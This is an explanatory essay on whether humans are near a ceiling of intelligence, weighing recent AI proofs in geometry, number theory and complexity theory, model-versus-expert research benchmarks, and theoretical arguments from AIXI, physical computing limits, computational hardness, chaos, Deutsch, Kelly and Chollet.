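The Swiss mathematician Hugo Hadwiger asked in 1957 how many smaller copies of a solid it takes to cover the original if the copies can't be rotated. A cube takes eight, because each smaller cube can cover only one corner. Hadwiger conjectured that eight copies are enough for any solid without dents or holes, and nobody proved this for almost 70 years.

Dror Aiger, Sariel Har-Peled and Goran Zuzic have now proved it, as Pravda.ru's *Нейросеть вошла в историю геометрии* reports. An experimental system based on Google's Gemini 4 model worked out how to prove it with very little human help. Covering a solid with smaller copies is equivalent to lighting its whole surface with lamps. Light from one direction leaves a boundary between the lit part and the shadow. For every solid except a parallelepiped (a box whose sides may slant), some direction makes this boundary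 short enough to divide into six parts, each of which a single lamp can light. Two more lamps light the rest of the surface, for a total of eight. A second system translated the proof into Lean, which found no gaps.

### Could people have found these proofs?

AI has now done better on these problems than people had, so the best human results were not the limit for every kind of system. People might have matched the AI results too, though, and the evidence on this differs from problem to problem.

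In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. He had asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat sheet can be the same distance apart, and believed that grids were close to the best arrangement. The model built enormous lattices in spaces of many dimensions and projected them onto the sheet, which gave far more pairs. In Rambler's *ИИ опроверг знаменитую геометрическую гипотезу 80-летней давности*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says the necessary ideas were already in the literature, although combining them took ingenuity. Samuel Mansfield of the University of Manchester says in the same article that mathematicians had hardly considered that Erdős might be wrong, and that few geometers know enough number theory to have found the answer. Will Sawin of Princeton soon used the same technique to get a slightly better result.

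People could very probably have solved that problem, but like Go professionals before AlphaGo, they shared an assumption that kept them from looking in the right place.

The 1939 Jacobian conjecture concerns when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed. In July Alpöge posted a counterexample with three variables, which he had found with an Anthropic model. It is 216 characters long, according to Lidovky.cz's *Jazykový model vyvrátil desítky let starou matematickou doměnku*. Mathematicians can check it fairly easily, but none had found it in 87 years.

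The Riemann proof is harder to judge. In March, Terence Tao of UCLA said mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but he thinks the full proof uses "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard says it is too early to tell how much of the proof is new.

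Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, may have been close to proving the Riemann hypothesis without AI. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, he released an unfinished proof that he had worked on for almost 12 years. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reprints the view of Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, that the proof is credible and has no major gaps. Masullo says the draft needs many corrections. If it holds up, a person could have proved the hypothesis without AI, but would have taken about a hundred times as long as Alpöge and Claude.

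Judging AI by the open problems it solves also makes it look better than it would on mathematics as a whole. Open problems are the ones people have failed to solve, so a system with different strengths could solve many of them even if it would have failed at much of what people have already proved. Companies are also more likely to announce successes than failures. But thezvi points out that this objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a test. Few expected AI to pass it so soon, and Tao had recently suggested 2050 for a proof with AI's help.

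### More thinking or better thinking

One mathematician might outdo another by having better ideas, thinking faster, reading more widely, or having a hundred copies of herself to try different approaches. People could in principle match the last three advantages with a larger team and more time.

AI systems do more thinking than people. Claude's explanation of the Riemann proof runs to over a quarter of a million pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, according to Understanding AI. Wide reading helped with Erdős's problem, which needed both geometry and number theory.

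But extra attempts achieve little without good judgement about what to try. If each character in the Jacobian counterexample could be any of 50 symbols, there would be about 10^367 strings of that length. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told New Scientist that trying every possibility would not have worked, so some insight must have narrowed the search.

A Microsoft Research proof of the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture, which dates from 1995, shows how important one idea can be. According to the conjecture, the best flat cut through a shape with many dimensions is worse than the best cut of any kind, flat or curved, by at most a fixed factor, however many dimensions there are. A Russian news report, *ИИ помог доказать 31-летнюю математическую гипотезу многомерной геометрии* (2026), describes how Zhao Song and Xinzhi Zhang had several AI agents work on the problem in parallel.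 Song and Zhang explored more than 100 approaches before the agents helped them find a promising criterion.

Song and Zhang then noticed that they could apply the criterion repeatedly, using each result to sharpen the last, and proved that the accumulated errors stayed bounded. AI agents working without people failed with a similar budget of text, so in this case more machine thinking did not make up for the lack of a good human idea.

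Tom Verhoeff, a retired mathematician in Eindhoven, saw the reverse. He was trying to prove a 1965 conjecture that, for a row of objects, some of them identical, you can go through every arrangement once by swapping neighbours, apart from a few small detours. Verhoeff worked with AI on a proof of about 150 pages, which took more than 100,000 lines of Lean. In September he asked a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to start again without seeing that proof. The same request had produced nothing useful in March, but this time the model found two new central ideas within hours. The resulting proof is under 30 pages long, according to IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026).

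That looks like better reasoning as well as more of it. The Riemann proof may also be less bulky than it seems, since Datta reports that a team has compressed its 17 million lines to about 76,000. That is fewer than Verhoeff's first proof had, although lines of Lean vary in how much they contain.

In another result from October, models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how slowly computers must solve certain logic puzzles. According to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, they reached nearly identical proofs on the same day. Luck in a long search cannot easily explain this result.

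### Choosing experiments

Mathematical proofs show what AI systems can do at their best, but not how they compare with a person given the same task and resources. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) makes that comparison for AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, and recruited 24 experts. At least two experts attempted each task. The expert or model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. Everyone used the same coding agent, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one AI chip.

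The main measure is how much computing someone needs to reach a given score:

efficiency = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time

If the best expert needs 20 hours and a model needs 10, the model's efficiency is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert, mostly in salary.

This does not show that the model is better than the best people in the world. There were 24 experts for eight tasks, so the best expert on each task was the best of about three. If skill follows a bell curve, the best of three is on average only 0.85 standard deviations above the mean for such experts.

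Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months. Their final scores, which measure improvement over a simple starting solution and ignore the computing used, have doubled only about every 15 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking leads to better choices. They made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting for results. It read more widely, predicted results and decided when it would abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose by 38 per cent, though this could be due to chance, and its total cost rose by 53 per cent. To some extent, then, a system can make better decisions by thinking more.

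The experts were still better at recognising lucky results. The strongest first measured how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. The tasks also made progress unusually easy to measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though that is too few tasks to be sure of the drop.

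### Inventing methods and judging ideas

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the solutions that models had submitted, and it found none with a major component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' solutions had one either. Someone with 40 hours of computing can usually do better by combining known methods than by looking for a new one, so these tasks are a poor test of invention.

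Models seem weaker at choosing which research to do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers tended to agree. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another researcher. With so few pairs, the model's score is barely distinguishable from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The test counts any disagreement with the researchers as a mistake, so it cannot detect judgement better than theirs.

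These results can't be converted to a common scale, such as IQ points or standard deviations above the best human. In mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, AI systems have proved things that no person had managed to prove, sometimes with an expert choosing the direction. In designing experiments, they have outperformed a handful of specialists by about a factor of two. When they judge research proposals, they agree with experienced researchers less often than another researcher would. The quality of feedback may explain part of the difference. Lean can reject a faulty proof soon after someone writes it, but it may take years to discover that a research topic was badly chosen.

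## Theoretical arguments about a limit for any mind

Some theorists have tried to define a scale of intelligence for every possible mind and work out the highest possible score. Others look for a limit in physics, in the mathematics of computation, or in how far ahead anyone can predict. A few think people have already reached the upper limit.

### Averaging over every task

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as average performance over all the tasks that a computer program could set. A mind's score is

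Σ 2^(−K) × V

The sum runs over all tasks. V is the total reward the mind can expect on a task, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that sets the task. Simple tasks count for more, since a task whose program is ten bits longer gets 1/1,024 of the weight. The weights add up to at most 1, so no mind can score above 1.

The scale therefore has a maximum score by design, and the mind that would reach it is AIXI, an imaginary agent that Hutter devised. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, explain in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that AIXI starts with every computable explanation of its surroundings and gives more weight to shorter ones. It drops explanations that conflict with what it observes, then picks the action with the highest expected reward across those that remain. Suppose it has seen the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8. A short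 program that keeps adding 2 predicts 10, while a longer program might print the same four numbers and then 31. AIXI keeps both explanations but considers 10 far more likely.

Nobody can build AIXI, because building it would require knowing what every possible program eventually produces. Some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. Real programs can come closer to AIXI with more computing, but the crudest versions need very rapidly increasing amounts of it to keep improving steadily.

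AIXI has the highest average score, but a program designed for one task may still beat it at that task. The average also depends on the programming language used to measure K, and it includes an endless number of tasks that nobody cares about. This definition sets a limit for any system, but we can't use it to find out how close people are to that limit, because nobody can compute a person's score.

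### Six ceilings

A mind could stop improving well before it reached AIXI's level. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists six points at which self-improving AI systems might stop improving.

| Ceiling | Why progress would stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | A perfect reasoner would still need experiments, and could still lose an unbalanced game |
| Available resources | Even the best design needs energy and matter, and our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars |
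| Type of hardware | The best silicon chip may be far below what physics allows |
| Type of algorithm | The best neural network may make poor use of its computing |
| Training data | Nobody has recorded the information that some skills depend on |
| Starting point | The first system may have flaws that stop it from getting as far as any of the other ceilings |

Physics and logic set the limit on intelligence itself, but inventors could remove several of the other limits. Ord thinks people who assume that a self-improving AI would become a perfect reasoner overlook how far below perfection it might stop. Human brains also have a hardware limit, because they all use neurons.

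Genewein and colleagues list several physical limits on computing. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Bremermann's limit caps how fast a given mass can process information, and the Bekenstein bound caps how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. The table gives these limits for an object with the weight, size and 20-watt power supply of a human brain.

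| Limit | Highest value for a brain-sized object | Estimate for a real brain |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle | 7 × 10^21 bits erased per second | 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second |
| Bremermann's limit | 2 × 10^50 bits processed per second | 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second |
| Bekenstein bound | About 10^42 bits stored | 4 × 10^14 bits |

The comparison is rough, because one operation in a brain may erase many bits. Even so, physics appears to allow far more computing than a brain does in the same space and with the same power. This does not show how much more intelligent a mind could be, since a thousand times as much computing would not necessarily make anyone a thousand times better at reasoning.

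### Multiplying grids of numbers

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that no one can do a task in fewer than a certain number of steps. A recent example concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each number in the answer is a sum of products, one for every column of the first grid. Multiplying two 2-by-2 grids gives four numbers, each the sum of two products, so the school method takes eight multiplications.

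According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that eight multiplications were the minimum, but found a way to use seven. His method also works on large grids, because you can cut a grid into four blocks and treat each block as a single number. Doubling the width then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight. The work for a grid n numbers wide grows as n raised to some power, and mathematicians spent the next 55 years looking for methods with a lower power.

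| Method or bound | Power of n | Increase in work when the width doubles |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best method before October 2026 | 2.37 | 5.2 times |
| Best possible | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| Writing down the answer | 2 | 4 times |

Until this autumn, nobody could rule out that the number of steps needed to multiply two grids of numbers of width n grows as n^2. An exponent of 2 was the only proven lower bound, and researchers often conjectured that it was the true value, as Alman and Li (2026) note. In October OpenAI published methods with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November it published a proof, written by an AI model, that no method can have a lower exponent. Multiplying the two grids takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости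 умножения матриц* (2026). For grids 10,000 wide, that minimum is 500 million, while the school method takes a trillion multiplications.

The proof links the problem to that of checking several separate lists for repeated items. A network of simple steps can do this by sorting each list and comparing neighbouring items. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that a faster way to multiply grids would let someone compress many of these networks into one. The compressed network would be smaller than the smallest one that can do the job, which is a contradiction.

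Computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found a second important result in the proof: any circuit of logic gates that checks a list for repeats must grow faster than the list. Researchers had been trying to prove something of this kind since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced the result, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone there had noticed it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*.

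The limit of 9/4 applies to methods that use ordinary arithmetic to get exact answers for any grid. People can still take shortcuts when a grid is mostly zeros or when an approximate answer will do. IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026) adds that the power describes only how the work grows for very large grids, and that actual speed also depends on memory, hardware and constant factors. Programs may still have plenty of room to get faster at everyday sizes.

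9/4 is a task ceiling. Human mathematicians had lowered the power from 3 to 2.37, 84 per cent of the way to the limit, without knowing where the limit was. Many had guessed its value wrongly.

### A sum with no shortcut

The day before, Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of the statement VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The statement concerns two quantities that look almost the same, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In a larger grid, both combine one product for every way of choosing one number from each row and column. The permanent adds all of these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them.

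A grid 20 wide has about 2.4 billion billion such products. A computer can still find the determinant in a few thousand steps, because adding one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged and soon turns most of the grid into zeros. Adding rows together changes the permanent, so this shortcut fails. Mathematicians had suspected since the late 1970s that no other shortcut would work either.

VP is the class of formulas that can be evaluated using a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³ or n^10. VNP contains VP and includes the permanent. The new proofs confirm that the two classes differ, so the number of operations needed to calculate the permanent eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, whatever the method.

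This matters outside mathematics because the permanent can count possible arrangements. For example, if a grid has a 1 wherever a person can do a job and a 0 elsewhere, its permanent is the number of ways to give everyone a different job. No mind can find a fast arithmetic formula for that number in general. But in 2004 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda published a method that uses random sampling to estimate it to any desired accuracy in a reasonable time. For planning a workforce, such an estimate would be almost as useful as the exact number.

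### Hard problems and small advantages

Some writers conclude from results like these that machines can never get far ahead of people. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* sets out the reasoning, drawing on essays by the technology writer Ramez Naam and by Nathan Myhrvold. The argument is that most important problems become much harder as they get bigger, so even the best mind can solve only slightly bigger problems than its rivals can. It also gains only slightly more by solving them, so extra intelligence should make little difference.

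How strong this argument is depends on how fast the difficulty grows. Suppose one mind has a million times as much computing as another.

| Work needed for a problem of size n | What a million times the computing adds |
|---|---|
| n | Problems 1,000,000 times as big |
| n^2.25 | Problems 464 times as big |
| n³ | Problems 100 times as big |
| 2^n | 20 more items |

If the work doubles with every extra item, someone who could handle 50 items with one computer can handle only about 70 with a million. Naam has this kind of problem in mind.

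Gwern replies that few practical problems require an exact answer in the worst case. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is a famous hard problem, yet people have solved it exactly for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length. The theory also ignores constant factors. A mind that is a thousand times faster than another will get very different results on many real problems, even if the time each needs grows equally steeply with the size of the problem.

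People can often avoid the hard problem altogether. Breaking a good cipher by calculation may take longer than the age of the universe, so spies steal the key or read the message before anyone encrypts it. Beliefs about which problems are hard can also be wrong, as the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October showed.

Small advantages also add up. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2,882, and a leading chess program of 2016 was rated 3,358. The program should score an average of about 94 per cent against him. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it should win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

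Naam also argues that an AI could not keep designing better successors. He calculates that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could design a mind only √2 (about 1.4) times as intelligent as they are, or 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Gwern points out that the AI could copy itself to get an equally intelligent successor. Naam's calculation illustrates how returns can shrink, but shrinking returns need not stop progress, especially if the AI can also get more computers.

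Comparing cats with people also tests Naam's argument. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a person about 86 billion, or 113 times as many. The mathematics of hard problems is the same for both, so Naam's reasoning might suggest that people would do only slightly better than cats, but they do much better. Computational hardness therefore can't be what would keep machines near the human level, although it does prevent any mind from solving some very large problems exactly.

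### How far ahead anyone can predict

Other sceptics point out that the world is hard to predict. Small errors in a forecast grow with time, and in chaotic systems they grow exponentially. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Halving the error in today's measurements then makes the forecast useful for two more days. Measurements a thousand times as accurate would add about 20 days, and measurements a million times as accurate would add only about 40. Even a mind with perfect judgement would face this limit, because it comes from errors in the measurements.

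Sotala accepts that such limits exist but asks whether people are anywhere near them. One source of evidence is the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock had volunteers forecast world events, such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. Tetlock measured their accuracy with the Brier score, which is 2(1 − p)² when someone gives an event a probability p and it happens. A forecast of 100 per cent then scores a perfect 0, one of 80 per cent scores 0.08, and one of 50 per cent scores 0.5.

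The best volunteers, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, averaged 0.25 in the first year, compared with 0.37 for the others. The superforecasters' average fell to 0.07 in the second year, although easier questions could explain some of the improvement. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than other volunteers were about events 100 days away. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects, and they worked from public information. Ordinary forecasters were therefore far from the limit set by the unpredictability of events.

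It is harder to say how far the superforecasters were from this limit. People seem to keep track of only about three causes at once when they imagine how a situation will develop, while computer models can include thousands of variables. Sotala thinks an AI could gain an advantage by following many lines of research in parallel and combining them. Teams of forecasters did better than individuals, which fits this idea. But the accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance three to five years ahead, and nobody knows whether a better mind could extend that range by decades or only by months.

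A mind does not always have to predict what it can control. Engineers cannot forecast the exact height of a river on a given day next year, but they can build a wall that is high enough for almost any flood. However, controlling things and learning about them both take time and materials. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments run in real time unless someone can simulate them accurately. To learn how many patients survive for ten years after a new treatment, even a perfect scientist may have to wait ten years.

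### Can people understand anything?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind can understand. The idea comes from Turing's proof that one simple computing machine can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the same rules, so no machine can carry out a calculation that is beyond people in principle. Deutsch accepts that other minds may be faster or have more memory, but people can gain speed and memory by using computers.

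*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a story by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, disputes the argument that nothing can be more intelligent than humans because a person could simulate anything smarter. The argument is made by Mr Humman, a weak chess player who also believes that he has reached the "top tier" of chess, where nobody can be better than anyone else. A young woman named Tessa answers that the same reasoning would make an unprogrammed computer chip as intelligent as a person, since the chip can simulate anything too. She adds that someone could work through a language model's calculations with pen and paper without understanding what the model was reasoning about.

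These calculations support her argument. A model with a trillion weights needs about two trillion arithmetic steps to produce one word, if it uses every weight. At one step a second, a person would take some 63,000 years. Taking in the weights, at one byte each and 10 bits a second, would take about 250 lifetimes of 100 years each. Gwern makes the same point with an ant, which might understand human civilisation if it had billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks. No such ant exists, and the notebooks would contain most of the understanding.

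Deutsch could fairly object that his claim is that people can form new concepts that make a complicated subject simple enough to grasp, not that they can copy out sums. There is some evidence for this claim. Chess grandmasters learned several of AlphaZero's ideas during a single experiment, and Go professionals improved after programs overtook them. But learning an idea is much easier than discovering it. Even if people can eventually understand everything, another mind might discover in a week what would take them a thousand years, and most people would call that mind more intelligent.

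### Many kinds of intelligence

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions and can't be placed on a single scale, so it makes no sense to call a machine "smarter than humans". A calculator, for example, is better than any person at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation.

Kelly is right about minds that are roughly equal. Suppose we compare two minds on ten unrelated abilities and neither has an overall advantage. The chance that a particular one is ahead on all ten is 1 in 1,024. But if one mind's average lead equals the standard deviation (SD) of the differences between them, it will be ahead on all ten 18 per cent of the time. If its average lead is 3 SD, that rises to 99 per cent. A big enough gap therefore makes one mind better in every way, and we can tell this without a single scale of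 intelligence.

Chess also involves many skills, and Yudkowsky's character Tessa uses it to answer Mr Humman, who makes Kelly's objection. One player may be better at attacking and another at defending, but a strong player makes better moves than a weak one in most positions, so a single rating predicts results well. She adds that the same objection would imply that a person is no smarter than a squirrel. Kelly's argument still applies to current AI systems, which are better at proving theorems than at judging research proposals. It suggests that each ability has its own limit, and that a mind could be near some limits and far from others.

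The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain develops in a human body and learns from other people, and most of what anyone achieves relies on the tools and knowledge of a civilisation. A better brain in the same surroundings might therefore achieve little more. Chollet also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all problem-solving methods perform equally well on average when all possible problems are given equal weight.

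The theorem has little force in a world with regular patterns, where past events help predict future ones. Someone who has watched the sun rise every morning has good reason to expect it to rise tomorrow, whereas ten heads in a row don't help predict the next coin toss if every sequence of results is equally likely. Legg and Hutter avoid the problem by giving simple worlds more weight, which is why AIXI can score higher than other agents.

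The point about surroundings is stronger, but it does not set a fixed limit. People with Stone Age brains now fly aircraft and sequence genomes because their surroundings changed. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues had to specify a date when they tried to define superintelligence. Their standard is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Without the date, the experts could in theory build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem.

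Chollet has since proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently someone learns new skills from limited experience. That measure might have a maximum too, because a reasoner can learn only so much from a given set of observations. AIXI's prediction method makes the fewest mistakes possible on average over all computable worlds.

### A limit at some multiple of ours

Hugh Howey guesses that machines will stop at some multiple of the human level. This avoids both extremes and is reasonable, since most kinds of growth level off eventually. But a multiple means little without a scale. If ratings for people and chess programs were comparable, Stockfish's Elo rating of 3,792 would be 1.35 times Carlsen's 2,804. But Elo ratings are logarithms of a simpler measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players gives the odds that one beats the other. On that measure, Stockfish would be almost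 300 times as strong as Carlsen.

Ord gives another example, a system whose accuracy on a task improves from 99 to 99.9 per cent. Its accuracy is now close to a ceiling, but it works ten times as long between mistakes, and that time goes to infinity as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. Howey could therefore be right or wrong about the same machine, depending on the scale used.

### Limits on minds and limits on tasks

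Many of these arguments limit what a mind can achieve rather than how able it can be. A perfect mathematician would still need at least 500 million multiplications to multiply two grids of numbers 10,000 wide, and a perfect meteorologist would have imperfect measurements. Neither fact limits how good someone can be at choosing what to calculate or measure. The physical limits apply more directly to minds, because they restrict how much a mind of a given size can compute and remember. AIXI's score, which is unreachable, is the only one of these limits that applies to general ability.

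Only two of the arguments suggest that the limit could be near the best humans. Deutsch's is about what people could understand with unlimited time, which nobody has. Kelly's is more of a question, since he asks what evidence we have that humans are not the limit. Part of the answer is physical evidence that a brain uses a tiny fraction of the computing that its mass and energy could support. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had reached the highest level possible for any mind with a brain that had to run on 20 watts and grow from a single cell. Genewein and colleagues similarly think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count large groups of AI systems working together. They work mostly at Google DeepMind, which is trying to build such systems, but that does not affect the argument about coincidence.
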